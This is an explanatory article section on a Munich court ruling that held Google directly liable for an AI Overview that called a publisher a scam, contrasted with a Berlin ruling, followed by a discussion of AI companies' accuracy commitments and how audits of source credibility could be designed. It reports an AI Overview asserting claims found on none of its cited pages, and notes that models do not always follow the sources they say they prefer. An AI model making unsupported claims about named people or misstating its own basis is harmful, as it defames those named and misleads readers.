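A German court has considered a case in which an AI Overview made a false statement that no website had made. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people searching for a Munich publishing company. Those who searched for the two together got an Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. It linked the company and a related publisher to subscription traps and to other businesses that really were dubious.

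On 28 May the regional court in Munich granted most of the interim injunction the publishers had requested, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in the harm a linked page causes. The search engine is therefore liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court instead held Google directly liable.

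LG München I (2026) gave two main reasons in its judgment. The Overview evaluated the results in its own words and structure, with a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. It also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publishers.

Google argued that readers could see the links and knew they should check AI-generated text. The court replied that readers' chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse the person who made it. It compared readers of an Overview to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, whom German courts already protect from false headlines. An Overview is complete in itself, so readers have no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Pew's browsing records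 support the court's view of how people read.

The court also considered whether Google could realistically check. A search engine can't investigate every page it links to, but it can compare its own text with the pages it used. The judges left open whether this duty begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar text. Google later told the court that the text had changed, and newer Overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

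The ruling fills a gap for people defamed by an AI answer. They can't sue the cited websites, which never made the claim, and the court noted that the EU's AI Act only lets them complain to a regulator. The ruling does less for readers, because the publishers won on the grounds that the Overview damaged their reputation. Wrong advice about a bump on a child's head damages nobody's reputation, so this kind of lawsuit can't correct it.

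Other courts may disagree with the Munich ruling. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the Berlin view fits the technology better and that broad liability could lead providers to remove too much. The two cases involved different areas of law, so the decisions don't directly contradict each other. Google plans to appeal against the Munich ruling and calls the errors "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

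Providers can't make every answer correct, so Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google might withdraw Overviews in Germany if the ruling stands. A more limited response would be to stop answering questions about whether a named company is dishonest. That would protect dishonest companies as well as honest ones, but people who asked would at least get a list of sources to look up.

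### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made public commitments about evidence or uncertainty. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks possible responses from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated (no more or less confident than the evidence warrants) and sceptical of unreliable websites.

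Google's commitments mostly cover its search products. It promises to hold sources on health and money to a higher standard. Techdirt reports that Google responded to the Munich ruling by saying it invests in quality so that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate.

Auditors could test the first two commitments directly. They could sort answers into OpenAI's five classes and count how many fall into each. To test calibration, they could collect claims labeled 80% likely in Claude's answers and check whether about 80% are true. Google's promise is harder to test because an "overwhelming majority" could mean 89% or 99%.

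Companies do run their own tests. OpenAI's SimpleQA, for example, marks short factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But a model can answer such questions from memory, so the results don't show how it chooses between web pages. The outside audits by Xu and colleagues and the European Broadcasting Union measured sourcing in real products, but they weren't designed to test these written commitments.

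Asking a model about its principles is no substitute for a test, because models don't always follow the sources they say they prefer.

### Who decides which sources are credible?

An audit of source selection needs credibility ratings, and people disagree about who should give them. The ratings may reflect the raters' politics. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites than ordinary search results did, so a rater who favoured left-leaning sites would underrate the Overviews' credibility.

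Such a bias matters less when an audit compares two sets of sources than when it scores one. Suppose a rater marks right-leaning sites 0.10 too low, and these sites make up 30% of an Overview's sources and 20% of the results page's. The bias lowers the Overview's average by 0.03 and the page's by 0.02, so it changes the difference between them by only 0.01. That is far too small to explain the 0.110 lead that Xu and colleagues found for Overviews over the full results page, but it is larger than the 0.006 difference they found when they counted only the first five links, so that smaller difference can't support a conclusion. Auditors can also compare sites only with others of the same political leaning, whether left, centre or right.

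Using several ratings shows whether a result depends on the rater. Xu and colleagues repeated their full-page comparison with three other measures. Two also favoured the Overviews. The third, which scores sites using a graph, showed a small difference in the other direction that could be due to chance. Agreement between ratings is weaker evidence if the ratings draw on the same experts.

A single approved list of sources would be more dangerous if a regulator or provider used it than it is in a research paper. If a regulator judged Google by one list, Google would have a strong reason to cite only sites that scored well on it. New, local and specialist publishers, which often have no rating, would lose readers even if they were accurate. Whoever controlled the list would also come under political pressure, which may already have affected how Google handles questions about Covid. Regulators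 should instead require companies to publish which sources they use and let several groups rate those sources, without making any rating a condition for appearing in an answer.

Many checks don't require ranking publishers. An auditor can test whether a cited page supports a claim in the same way for *The New York Times* and for an unknown blog. The Munich court made a similar check when it searched the cited pages for the alleged link between the companies and didn't find it. People with opposite politics can usually agree on whether a page contains a statement, and the two people who checked verdicts for Xu and colleagues agreed almost perfectly.

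An answer that accurately repeated a false page, such as the satirical post about the boxing match, would still pass these checks. To catch such errors, auditors need questions whose answers they can establish independently, such as the date of a voting deadline or the result of a match. The choice of questions can also be biased. If auditors publish the questions and marking schemes after retiring them, critics can point out what is missing and run their own tests.
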